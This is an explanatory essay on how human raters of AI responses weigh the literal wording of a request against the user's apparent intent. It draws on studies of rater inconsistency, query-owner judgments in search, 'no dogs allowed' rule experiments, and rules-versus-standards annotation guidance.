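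The researchers applied the repeat check to PRISM, a dataset in which people score AI responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points differently, with an average difference of 35 points. They classified 25 of these (57 percent) as missing preferences, 14 as constructed preferences, four as task confusion and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because a reader could see the answer as balanced or as evasive.

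The 57 percent is a share of cases selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that 57 percent of all ratings lack a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues classify an unstable rating as a missing preference when the content gives no plausible basis for one, so they classify every unstable rating of a greeting this way. A rater who was distracted, or who used the scale differently on different days, would produce the same numbers.

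The wording check used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a prompt is. On three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7 percent of the score pairs differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. These people were judging prompts, not AI responses, but the result is relevant to intent because they seem to have reacted to wording when the meaning was the same.

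Inconsistent raters also tended to give lower harm scores. The scale may partly explain this, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts, so their inconsistency did not simply average out.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the raters' inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks and judged clear cases consistently. They concede that nobody yet knows how common missing preferences are in the data developers train on, or whether filtering them out would improve a reward model.

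The test's developers point out the limit that matters most for intent-first guidance, which is that a rater can pass every consistency check while measuring the wrong thing. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass, and so will one who always follows the literal wording. To detect this, researchers have to interview raters about how they understand the criterion or compare patterns of answers across groups.

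### Disagreement as noise and as information

Researchers have long disputed how to handle conflicting ratings. Many treat disagreement as noise around a single true answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes the usual remedies: taking a majority vote, having raters discuss their differences, or setting difficult items aside. NVIDIA's practice of discarding pairs with widely separated ratings is an example of this approach. A more elaborate version goes back to Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, which estimates the hidden true answers and each rater's error rates together, according to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026).

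Research on search engines offers some support for treating disagreement as noise. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), two new judges per topic re-rated documents from an established test of search systems. They often disagreed with the original judgments, but the ranking of the systems stayed stable. Random disagreements tend to cancel out when comparing systems' overall quality.

Other researchers treat disagreement as information about how people differ. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored the winning response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. A language model trained on those rewards learns to serve one group of users as if everyone wanted the same thing. The researchers also trained a reward model on all the individual ratings to predict a range of possible scores for each response. This model was clearly better at identifying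 the pairs that divide people.

Kraus and Kroll also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They retell how researchers at UCLA designed a scheme for classifying violence on television and concentrated on getting high agreement. The raters agreed with each other, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

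One approach is to treat disagreement among raters according to how subjective the task is. If raters count the times a name appears in a document and get different results, at least one of them has made an error, because only one result is correct. Disagreement about whether language is sexist is informative because people draw on their experience and beliefs to identify it. Tasks between these extremes can be well defined by guidelines but still produce some reasonable disagreement.

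Judging intent seems to belong in that middle group. A user usually wanted something in particular, so a rater's judgment of intent can be wrong, unlike a preference for short answers. But the user may have left too little evidence for anyone else to tell what they wanted. The split among raters may then be useful as a rough estimate of how often different users would mean different things by the same words.

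If most raters judge by literal wording, a statistical model that infers the true answer from their ratings will tend to infer the literal one, and will mark as unreliable the minority who followed the guidance. Keeping every rating preserves the minority's view but gives the developer no reason to prefer it. With either approach, the developer needs a standard of correctness from outside the pool of raters.

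### Comparing outsiders with the person who asked

The natural standard is the person who made the request. Researchers are outsiders too, unless they wrote the request themselves.

Search researchers have studied this problem for much longer than AI researchers have. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of judge who decided whether documents were relevant to a search. "Gold" judges were task experts who had devised the search topics, "silver" judges were task experts who hadn't, and "bronze" judges had neither devised the topics nor had expertise in the task. The three groups agreed poorly with one another. Replacing one group with another produced small but consistent changes in how search systems scored and ranked, and the paper concludes that bronze judges may not be an adequate substitute for gold ones. Like bronze judges, most contract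 raters of AI responses neither wrote the requests they judge nor are experts in the task.

The best large-scale evidence comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) used about 2.5 million pairs of search results for which the real searcher had indicated a preference, usually at or near the time of the search. They measured how accurately other people and the language model GPT-4 predicted those preferences. Compared with typical crowd workers, closely supervised and trained crowd workers were 19 percent more accurate, Microsoft employees 24 percent and GPT-4 28 percent.

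Thomas and colleagues give no absolute error rate, but a minimum can be calculated from these figures. GPT-4's accuracy can't have exceeded 100 percent, so typical crowd workers' accuracy can't have exceeded 100/1.28, or about 78 percent. They missed the searcher's preference on at least about 22 percent of pairs, and probably more. Employees, the closest equivalent to researchers, were less accurate than GPT-4, so they missed some too. These misses include errors from carelessness and close calls as well as misunderstandings.

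The paper also describes a misunderstanding that resembles a literal reading. Some people type a company's name into a search engine because they want to go to its website. A judge who doesn't realize this will give the website no more credit than pages about the company. Thomas and colleagues point out that more ratings from the same pool of judges won't correct this.

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), people labeled the emotions they had meant to express in their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral," and other people then labeled the same posts. Averaged across the emotions, annotators from the writer's own group identified 29 percent of those the writer had reported, and annotators from outside it identified 24 percent. The result shows that readers can miss much of what a writer means, though raters should miss less because requests to an AI system usually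 state their purpose more plainly than a post states a feeling.

The person who asked can also misjudge a response. Thomas and colleagues note that misleading captions or unreliable pages can sway searchers, which is why Microsoft's staff reviewed the searches. An applicant might likewise prefer a confident response that is wrong.

A developer could build conflict items by collecting requests from people who can still explain them. Chouldechova and Mease did something similar at Google in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, where judges supplied queries from their own recent searches. For the cover letter, the researcher would have to show the applicant both responses and ask which would have been more useful. Asking what the request meant would not be enough, because an applicant who never noticed the wrong company name had no intention about it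 to report.

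## How often people read instructions literally when the purpose points elsewhere

A developer with a set of conflict items could mix them into ordinary rating work and count how often raters chose the literal response. No developer appears to have published such a check, though some may have run one privately.

The closest research on preference data counts conflicts between principles, not between an instruction's wording and its purpose. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Buyl and colleagues compare how human raters, reward models and language models judge responses when broad principles leave them room for discretion. They measure, among other things, how often one principle prevails when two favor different responses. The same method would measure literal reading if one principle were to follow the wording and the other were to serve what the user meant. According to *Principles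 Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a paper that applies the philosophy of interpretation to AI, which principles take priority in practice can differ across datasets and annotators.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* breaks a rater's choice into steps. The rater interprets the request, works out which principles apply, decides which takes priority if they conflict, and picks a response. A rater may therefore choose a literal response for at least two reasons. They may have missed the user's purpose, or they may have seen it and decided that the wording should take priority.

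Experiments on rules can help separate these explanations. Researchers tell people the wording of a rule and its purpose, then ask whether someone broke it. A participant who judges by the wording is unlikely to have missed the purpose, because the researchers stated it. These participants were not rating AI responses and had no guidance to put intent first.

### Four customers in a restaurant

The experiments grew out of a 1958 debate between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart argued that the rule's wording plainly covers ordinary cars, and that nobody needs to consider its purpose to see this. Fuller asked about a working Second World War truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. He thought the park should obviously allow it, and that people can see why only by asking what the rule is for.

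Researchers study how people judge such cases by varying the wording and the purpose separately. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026), participants read about four customers at a restaurant that posted the notice "Dogs are forbidden" to stop unruly pets from making noise.

| | Defeats the purpose | Does not defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|
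| **Breaks the wording** | Vicky brings her noisy dog | Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog |
| **Does not break the wording** | Paula brings her squawking parrot | Josh brings a friend to lunch |

Judging by wording or by purpose leads to the same verdict on the noisy dog and the human guest, but to different verdicts on the other two cases. Louis breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, which is a text-only violation, and Paula defeats its purpose without breaking its wording, which is a purpose-only violation. A literal reader would say that Louis broke the rule and Paula didn't, while someone who judged by purpose would say the opposite.

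Some conflict items pair a response that follows the wording but defeats the purpose with one that breaks the wording but serves the purpose. Suppose a user writes, "Cut this email to one paragraph so my manager can take it in at a glance." One response is a dense paragraph of 200 words, and the other is two short paragraphs totaling 40 words. The dense paragraph is like the parrot, and the shorter version is like the service dog. In the example of the cover letter with the wrong company name, by contrast, both responses do what the user literally asked, and the rule experiments are less informative about pairs of that kind.

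### Clear cases in Brazil

*An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) reports four studies run in Portuguese, mostly with Brazilians. In the first, 272 volunteers read that a restaurant owner had banned dogs to keep animals from bothering customers, after one dog ran around and barked. Each volunteer judged four of eight incidents. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how clearly the thing in the restaurant was a dog and how clearly it bothered other customers.

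| What the customer brought | Said the rule was broken | Was a dog (1–7) | Bothered customers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a pig costume | 98% | 5.80 | 4.72 |
| Misbehaved dog | 96% | 6.31 | 4.94 |
| Quiet dog that looked like a toy | 90% | 6.10 | 2.58 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.45 | 2.52 |
| Taxidermied dog | 44% | 4.99 | 3.09 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 2.34 | 4.62 |
| Cat | 23% | 1.71 | 3.84 |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.40 | 2.18 |

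Most of these judgments follow the rule's wording. The quiet dog hardly bothered anyone, yet 90 percent of participants said its owner broke the rule. The robot dog was nearly as much of a nuisance as the misbehaved dog, but only 27 percent said its owner broke the rule.

The guide dog is an exception to this pattern. Participants were at least as sure that it was a dog as they were about the quiet dog, and they thought the two bothered customers about equally little. But the share who saw a violation was 42 percentage points lower for the guide dog, far more than sampling error would explain with about 136 people judging each incident. Neither the wording nor the stated purpose can explain the gap. Participants may have assumed that a ban on dogs never covers guide dogs, or been reluctant to blame the owner.

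The rate of literal readings was 48 percent in one case and 90 percent in another, though both violated only the text of the same rule. If a developer tested raters on items where wording and purpose conflict, the result would likewise depend heavily on which items the developer chose.

The second study used four rules, about shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping in a station and phones in class. Struchiner and colleagues wrote all four types of case for each rule and showed them to 200 volunteers. On average, participants had a 62 percent probability of saying the rule was broken when a case violated only its text, compared with 22 percent when a case violated only its purpose. They therefore followed the literal wording 62 percent of the time in the first type of case and 78 percent in the second.

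These figures may overstate how much the wording influenced participants, because the violations of purpose were less clear than the violations of wording. On a seven-point scale, participants' ratings of whether someone had violated the wording were 3.64 points higher when the person had, but their ratings of whether someone had violated the purpose were only 1.55 points higher when the person had. Struchiner and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for how serious the two kinds of violation were, and that there may be no common scale for comparing them.

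Wording could appear to affect verdicts more than purpose largely because of how the researchers wrote the cases. In their statistical model, breaking the wording had an effect of 3.76 on the verdict and defeating the purpose had an effect of 2.04, both measured in log-odds. Dividing each effect by the change in participants' ratings gives about 1.0 per point for wording and 1.3 per point for purpose. This adjustment is too rough to show that purpose counts for more.

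### How one extra question changed the verdicts

In both studies, participants answered questions about the wording and the purpose alongside the main question. Struchiner and colleagues suspected that the extra questions were affecting the verdicts. In a third study, 175 people judged borderline cases, and each answered only one type of question: whether the person in the case broke the rule, did what the wording forbids, or deserved blame.

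Average verdicts on whether the rule was broken now correlated about as strongly with blame (0.61) as with the wording (0.55). In one case, about a rule against objects at a fair, participants mostly agreed that the person had done what the wording forbids (an average of 5.79 out of 7). But nobody who answered the blame question blamed the person at all, and the average for breaking the rule was only 1.82. Only about ten people answered each question about each case, so the individual averages are unreliable.

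The fourth study went back to clear cases and tested the extra questions directly, with 364 people. When participants weren't asked about blame, they treated the two conflict cases alike, with average agreement that the person broke the rule at 3.46 out of 7 for text-only violations and 3.54 for purpose-only violations. When the form also asked about blame, the average rose to 4.58 for text-only violations but stayed at 3.45 for purpose-only violations. Among participants with legal training, the blame question had an effect in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant.

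Struchiner and colleagues explain this by how people understand questions in conversation. If a friend asks how the bread was and then how the meal was, you will probably take the second question to be about everything except the bread. Similarly, a participant who has just said whether someone deserves blame may assume that the question about the rule is about something other than blame, and so consider only the rule's wording. Another possibility is that people sometimes say "broke the rule" to express disapproval, and that a separate question about blame gives them another way to do so.

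NVIDIA's and Apple's rating forms have several questions too. By analogy, raters who have just scored how useful a response was might read a question about following instructions more literally than they otherwise would. The effect on a question about overall helpfulness is harder to predict. In the Brazilian study, adding a question about the wording didn't shift the verdicts toward purpose.

### Fifteen countries and a matching game

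Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, tested whether these results hold outside Brazil. Their studies had 5,794 participants in total and included a survey experiment in 15 countries. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the rules, a law meant to prevent accidents by punishing drivers if a breathalyzer finds any trace of alcohol. A driver who has used mouthwash containing alcohol violates only the wording of this law, while a driver who has taken ecstasy violates only its purpose.

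Both wording and purpose affected people's verdicts in every country, but people tended to follow the wording. This tendency was much stronger in some countries than in others. Hannikainen and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in how much people's moral opinion of an act affected whether they judged that it broke the rule. Developers recruit raters from many countries, so raters given the same guidance may start with different habits of reading instructions. The survey doesn't show whether intent-first guidance would remove those differences.

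Legal experts followed the wording more than lay people did, and were more inclined to set aside their moral opinion of the act. People who apply rules for a living may learn to do this, or the law may attract people who already think this way. But in the second Brazilian study, participants with some legal training judged the rule broken in 58 percent of cases that violated only its text and 25 percent of cases that violated only its purpose. These figures are very close to those for the whole sample, though many of the participants with legal training were still students.

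Hannikainen and colleagues then used a two-player game to test whether people favor the wording because it helps them agree.

1. The players have to decide whether someone's behavior breaks a rule.
2. They have an incentive to reach the same verdict, whatever that verdict is.
3. They can't communicate, so each has to predict what the other will decide.

The incentive made players follow the literal meaning more closely. The researchers attribute this to the wording being a focal point, an answer that people expect one another to choose when they can't talk. People may disagree about the morality of an act or the importance of a rule's purpose, but they can all see the wording.

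The 62 percent figure from Brazil can illustrate the incentive. If 62 percent of people would call a text-only violation a breach when judging for themselves, two people chosen at random agree only about 53 percent of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). A player would match 62 percent of these people by giving the literal verdict and 38 percent by giving the other, so even someone who favors the purpose does better by answering literally. If every player reasons this way, they all agree, but more than a third of them have given a verdict they don't believe.

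With the guide dog, a slight majority went the other way, so the same incentive would give the wording no advantage. The incentive favors whichever verdict players expect from each other. Raters are in a similar position if their pay or continued work depends on matching colleagues, and they may settle on the literal reading because it is the easiest to predict. If they all know that the guidance puts intent first, and the user's intent is obvious, they could settle on the intended reading instead. The developer's stored answers for gold items could push raters toward either reading.

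### Evidence from online participants

The participants most like AI raters are probably those in the study by Nunes and colleagues. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, which also supplied raters for MultiPref and HumanAgencyBench, and finished collecting data in January 2025. After exclusions, 115 people remained. Each judged 16 cases, four for each of four rules, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person broke the rule, with no time limit.

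About half the participants saw cases from an earlier experiment that were already online, and the others saw new cases that Nunes and colleagues had written to match. In one of the older cases, a blind man brings a guide dog and another customer brings a badly behaved monkey. Both wording and purpose affected people's verdicts. Breaking the wording raised ratings by 3.08 points in the older cases and 2.78 points in the new ones. The researchers hadn't expected this small difference, which suggests that even new cases carefully written to match old ones can slightly change how literally people judge.

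People also rated the same case differently, with an average standard deviation of 1.16 points across the cases. A pool of raters can therefore favor the literal wording on average and still include people who read the same instruction quite differently.

Replacing people with a language model might not solve the problem. Nunes and colleagues gave the same cases to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Breaking the wording raised the models' ratings by about 3.1 to 4.2 points in the older cases, at least as much as it raised people's. Four more recent models also gave ratings that closely tracked the human averages. Models trained to reproduce human judgments may also reproduce people's tendency to follow the wording.

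### Recovering a meaning and acting on it

People routinely infer meanings that nobody has stated. If a user asks an AI system, "Do you know any good lentil recipes?", few raters would prefer the response "Yes" to a recipe, even though "Yes" answers the literal question truthfully and completely. Linguists call this kind of implied meaning an implicature, and listeners recover it by asking why a cooperative speaker would have said those words.

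Tests of implicature may also indicate how literally people read. Nunes and colleagues cite Hu and others (2023), who found that language models identified what a speaker meant about as well as people did. They also cite work by Murthy and others (2023) on whether models can distinguish breaking a rule outright from exploiting a loophole in it. Similar performance by models and people doesn't establish how often people miss an implied meaning, so it can't be used to estimate how often raters read literally.

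Even a high score on such a test wouldn't show that people will judge by the intended meaning, because the test measures only whether they can recover it. Participants in the rule experiments didn't have to infer the purpose, and many still gave the literal verdict. If the conversational explanation for the effect of the blame question is right, participants became more literal about the rule because they were trying to work out what the researchers meant by the question. A developer who wants fewer literal ratings may need to teach raters what should decide the case, as well as how to spot what the user wanted.

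### From broken rules to better responses

Several differences between these experiments and rating work should make raters less literal than the participants were. The most important is that raters are asked which response is more helpful, which depends on its value to the user, so the purpose is harder to ignore. Participants were asked whether someone broke a rule, which many people think can happen without harm.

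Other research on rules supports this. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that people can hold someone culpable for violating the spirit of a law even when that person hasn't broken its letter. Almeida, Struchiner and Hannikainen (2023), in *Rule is a dual character concept*, report that about half of participants say that someone who blamelessly breaks a rule's wording has violated the rule. One explanation they consider is that saying "she violated the rule" implies blame, so people avoid saying it about someone blameless. If so, the answers partly reflect what people are willing to imply about a person, which has no obvious counterpart when a rater compares two emails.

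Intent-first guidance should also make raters less literal, because it tells them to judge by purpose. Participants in the experiments knew each rule's purpose, but nobody told them how much weight to give it.

The usual reasons for following a rule's wording are also weaker for a single request. Struchiner and colleagues list several, including that literal rules make it easier to predict what others will do and save officials from complicated moral decisions. Predictability matters more for a traffic law, which thousands of people may have to plan around, than for a request to shorten an email, which affects only one person. In the third Brazilian study, verdicts correlated more strongly with the wording for legal rules (0.75) than for other rules (0.51), and more strongly with blame for other rules (0.74) than for legal ones (0.43). The researchers doubt this result because it rests on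 few cases and the two sets weren't matched.

Other differences should make raters more literal. The experimenters stated each rule's purpose in a sentence, while a rater often has to infer it from a stranger's short request. When the purpose is uncertain, a rater may be sure only of the wording. If the email request had not mentioned the manager, for instance, a rater would have little reason to forgive the second paragraph.

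Raters may also have to defend their choices. Struchiner and colleagues speculate, but didn't test, that officials stick more closely to the wording when someone will review their decisions, because a literal reading is easier to justify than a theory about what a rule was for. A rater who expects an audit has a similar reason to read literally, since "the user asked for one paragraph" needs no further argument. Time limits matter too. In an earlier experiment that Nunes and colleagues describe, people relied less on wording when they had to answer quickly.

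Raters can also read the guidance itself literally. For example, a rater might strictly apply NVIDIA's line against unnecessary information and mark down a one-line warning that the user would have been glad to receive. That rater has put wording ahead of purpose, but in the developer's instruction rather than the user's.

The rule experiments settle little about raters, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a rater compares the two shortened emails, prefers one that doesn't violate the request, and picks at random if both or neither do. In the second Brazilian study, the probability of judging that a rule was violated was 62 percent when only its text was violated and 22 percent when only its purpose was. With those probabilities, the rater would choose the literal response about 70 percent of the time, assuming the two judgments are independent. In the fourth study, participants who weren't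 asked about blame treated the two kinds of violation alike, which would imply an even split. The same research group's results therefore support starting estimates of both 50 and 70 percent, before any allowance for the differences between judging a rule and rating a response.

A developer could measure those differences by giving three groups of raters the same set of conflict items like the emails. The first group would say which response better followed the instruction, the second would say which was more helpful, and the third would answer the second group's question with intent-first guidance. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the question affects ratings, and comparing the second and third would show how much the guidance adds.

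## How the wording of guidance affects consistency

How consistently raters apply guidance may depend on whether the developer writes it as rules or as a standard. For example, a rule might forbid driving faster than 55 miles per hour, while a standard might forbid driving at an excessive speed. Two police officers will rarely disagree about whether a car exceeded 55, but they may well disagree about whether 60 was excessive on an empty road.

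*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) summarizes how scholars of law and economics weigh the choice between rules and standards. Rules take more work to write, because the writer must decide in advance which facts matter. That work is worthwhile when similar cases come up often, since the writer does it only once. A standard leaves the work to whoever decides each case, which makes more sense when cases are rare and varied.

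Intent-first guidance is a standard rather than a set of specific rules because no developer can list in advance every mistake that could make a user's words misleading. There are many such mistakes, such as a leftover company name, a wrong date or a misunderstood term, and each one is rare.

In practice, standards and rules overlap. Facebook's public standards ban glorifying violence, but the company has also given its moderators unpublished instructions for handling particular kinds of graphic image. People who work under a standard may also turn it into private rules. Laux and colleagues suggest that someone labeling violent images might come to treat every picture of a bleeding person as violent. If each rater adopts a different shortcut for working out what users mean, each may judge consistently over time but disagree with the others.

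### An experiment with building entrances

Laux and colleagues tested both forms on 307 people recruited through Prolific. Each person looked at the same 100 photographs of building entrances and labeled them as barrier-free or not for someone in a wheelchair. The researchers randomly assigned one of three instructions, which stayed on the screen throughout:

- Rules: the entrance has no steps, although a doorstep or curb of up to 2 cm is acceptable, and any ramp is easy to use, safe and fitted with a handrail.
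- Incomplete rules: the entrance has no steps, although a small doorstep is acceptable if technically necessary, and any ramp is easy to use and safe.
- Standard: wheelchair users can get in without another person's help.

About half of each group could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

| Group | Correct labels | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
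| Rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | about 2.9 (calculated) |
| Standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Everyone offered a bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |
| Everyone not offered a bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Rules with a bonus | 86.7% | 3.4 |

The abstract reports that the best group, which had rules and a bonus, labeled 87.5 percent of the images correctly. The main text repeatedly gives 86.7 percent, and a figure caption rounds it to 87, so the lower number is more likely to be right. It implies that people with rules and no bonus labeled about 84.5 percent correctly.

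Full rules raised accuracy by 10.7 percentage points over the standard, which Laux and colleagues report as a 14 percent relative improvement, but people took 15 percent longer per image. With the bonus, accuracy rose by only 1.9 points and people took 27 percent longer. People given rules reported trouble with 14 images, compared with 18 under the standard, and 56 percent of them said their instructions had helped a lot, compared with 43 percent under the standard.

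The bonus made a statistically significant difference only for people who had the full rules. One likely reason is that the other participants didn't know exactly what the researchers would count as correct. Someone with the standard group's average accuracy would have had only about a 53 percent chance of getting eight out of ten, compared with 86 percent for someone with the best group's average. The size of the incentive is also unclear. Laux and colleagues describe £4.50 as the base payment for the whole study, which took under five minutes on average, but participants saw it described as an hourly rate. A participant who believed this would have thought the bonus was more than eight times the base pay.

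### Why the result may not carry over to intent

The main difficulty is that the researchers had labeled the photographs using the full rules, so participants who were given the rules had the criteria behind the answer key, while the others had to guess them. For example, a wheelchair user may be able to manage a ramp that has no handrail, so someone following the standard would reasonably call the entrance barrier-free, but the researchers would count that answer as wrong.

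The errors fit this explanation. On entrances the researchers had labeled as not barrier-free, people using the standard were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for people using the full rules. People with incomplete rules, which omitted the handrail, did no better on these images than people with the standard. So the advantage may have come largely from knowing about the handrail requirement, and putting instructions in the form of rules did little to improve accuracy without it.

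Laux and colleagues acknowledge the objection but reply that people with the rules still made mistakes, that the rules came from German building codes, and that differing personal interpretations of accessibility are undesirable. These are good reasons to use rules for building entrances, where the relevant facts are mostly visible and an authority has already decided which ones count. No similar code covers what a user wanted from a request, so a rater judging a conflict item has to infer the user's purpose. If a developer built the answer key from rules, it would test whether raters follow those rules, whether or not the rules capture what users mean.

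The experiment also measured how accurately participants matched an answer key, not how often they agreed with each other. It is therefore good evidence that specific instructions help people reproduce the author's decisions, but much weaker evidence about how consistently people apply a standard.

### Asking for facts instead of a verdict

A developer could try to avoid the problem by asking raters only for facts and using a formula to reach the verdict. For each response in a pair, raters might say whether it answered the request, whether it raised another problem and whether that problem was real. The developer would then decide how much each of the raters' answers counts.

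Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) show in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the verdict can change depending on whether people report an item's features or judge whether it violates a code. They invented four codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments on an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts, and 20 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each item in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, workers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. In the other condition, workers read the code and judged directly whether the item violated it.

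The factual questions led to more verdicts of violation under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Nearly 38 percent of the meals received significantly different verdicts in the two conditions. Among meals on which workers in the factual condition often disagreed, the share was 63 percent.

Part of this could be arithmetic. If workers wrongly reported each of three features 5 percent of the time, independently, the formula would mark about 14 percent of items with none of those features as violations. But workers also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often in the factual condition. That comparison is imperfect because people who judged violations were asked about the features afterwards, as reasons for their verdict. Someone who had just judged that a meal broke no rule might have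 been reluctant to tick "high sugar."

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether a lack of context explained why workers' factual answers differed from direct verdicts. They told another group what the factual questions were for, such as deciding whether a meal was healthy and wholesome. This group's answers still differed from direct verdicts under all four codes, and for meals and dogs the added context had no significant effect.

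In one study, people appeared to be more lenient when deciding whether someone broke a rule than when listing the facts that would make it a breach. If raters behave similarly, splitting an intent judgment into factual questions could remove the allowances they would make when judging a response as a whole. The study doesn't establish that this would happen with AI responses, and none of its participants had guidance to put purpose first.

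DeepMind split its guidance for raters of Sparrow, a dialogue system, into separate rules. In one task described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), a rater saw a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation, and then reported whether the attempt had succeeded. One rule was "Do not make assumptions about the user, only draw conclusions supported by the dialogue." In a separate task, raters chose the response they preferred at each turn of a conversation.

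Considering one rule at a time gives raters less to disagree about, but the rule about assumptions still requires judgment. If a response warns that a company name in a cover letter looks like a leftover from another application, one rater could call that an assumption about the user and another a conclusion the letter supports. A rater who has just spent several minutes trying to make the system fail may also be quicker to see a failure. Even if raters judged every rule correctly, a developer would still need something like the separate preference task to find out which response served the user better.

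### Recording the guideline behind each choice

When a rater picks the literal response, the choice alone doesn't show why. Under NVIDIA's guidance, for instance, a rater could prefer the spelling-only response because it is a natural interpretation of the request or because it is the shorter of two tied responses. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline applies to each item instead of choosing the final label. Researchers then use a fixed table to convert each guideline to a label.

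Hiding the labels is meant to stop people from deciding on an answer and then looking for a guideline to justify it. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that this was possible in an earlier project on antisemitism, where annotators recorded both the answer and the guideline.

In a small test, researchers compared ordinary labeling with a method in which annotators choose guidelines, which the researchers then convert into labels. Two pairs of annotators used 12 guidelines to judge whether 200 sentences, in two batches of 100, were subjective or objective. The pair who chose labels directly had chance-corrected agreement of 0.54 on the first batch and 0.62 on the second. The pair who chose guidelines had agreement of 0.46 and 0.58 on the converted labels, but only 0.29 and 0.39 on the guidelines themselves. Choosing guidelines took about 150 minutes per batch, compared with 60 for choosing labels.

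With only two people using each method, the difference in label agreement could easily reflect who was in each pair. The low agreement on guidelines is more informative, because the two annotators who picked guidelines usually chose the same label even when they picked different guidelines. People can therefore agree on an answer for different reasons. The annotators who labeled directly also said they increasingly relied on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences.

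For intent-first rating, the method would be most useful on a sample of conflict items. If most raters who chose the literal response cited the line about ties, the developer could rewrite that line. If they cited different lines, or no line fitted, the cause would probably be something other than that line.

### A revised codebook and the authors' own answers

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested more directly whether clearer guidance brings paid workers' judgments closer to those of the people who wrote it. The study looked at how people classify political texts using a codebook, a set of definitions and instructions for assigning labels. One task was to decide whether passages about foreign policy discussed an adversary's domestic politics. When the three researchers first classified 100 passages, their chance-corrected agreement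 was about 0.27. They then wrote a new codebook with clearer definitions, lists of what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. When they classified the passages again, their agreement rose to 0.64.

Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because the researchers were applying instructions they had just written. The test with crowd workers avoids this problem. The researchers randomly assigned U.S. workers to different tasks, and 10 workers used the original codebook while 12 used the revised one. Both groups classified the same 20 passages, half of which the researchers had chosen because language models disagreed about them.

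The workers agreed with one another much more when they used the revised codebook. Their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.05 to 0.36, and the published figures imply that two workers gave the same answer about 69 percent of the time, up from about 54 percent with the original. Their agreement with the authors rose much less, from 60 to 66 percent, which was not a statistically significant increase. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 17.

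If the workers and the codebook's writers had been converging on the same answers, agreement between the two groups should have risen further than it did. The simple model used earlier for OpenAI's summarization data predicts a rise from about 56 to 74 percent. The prediction is rough, because the writers' figures come from all 100 passages and the workers judged a harder selection. But the shortfall suggests that the workers came to agree partly by sharing a reading of the codebook that its writers didn't intend.

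Nakamura and colleagues describe a general tradeoff behind results like this. Reducing classification to a mechanical procedure, such as counting a keyword, can make it almost perfectly repeatable, but the count may no longer measure the concept of interest. Leaving more to the reader's judgment can capture the concept better but tends to produce more disagreement. They also warn that telling people to mark every unclear text "no" can raise agreement while making the labels less valid.

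### Two versions of guidance for a cover letter

The same tension appears if a developer writes guidance for the cover letter with the wrong company name. The developer could write a rule, such as "If a pasted letter names two companies, prefer a response that points this out," or a standard, such as "Prefer the response that better serves the user's purpose in writing the letter." Both favor the response that fixes the spelling and mentions the wrong name.

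Suppose the user pastes in a recommendation for a colleague moving from one company to another, and again asks the AI to fix the spelling. The letter has to name both companies, so raters who follow the rule will prefer a response with a pointless warning, and they will agree with each other almost perfectly.

The standard can give the wrong result for a different letter, a job application. One response corrects only the spelling. Another also rewrites the opening and changes "helped organize" to "led" because that sounds more impressive. A rater could choose the second response under the standard because it may be more likely to win an interview. But the user didn't ask for either change, and "led" makes the letter untrue. Raters would probably split on this pair.

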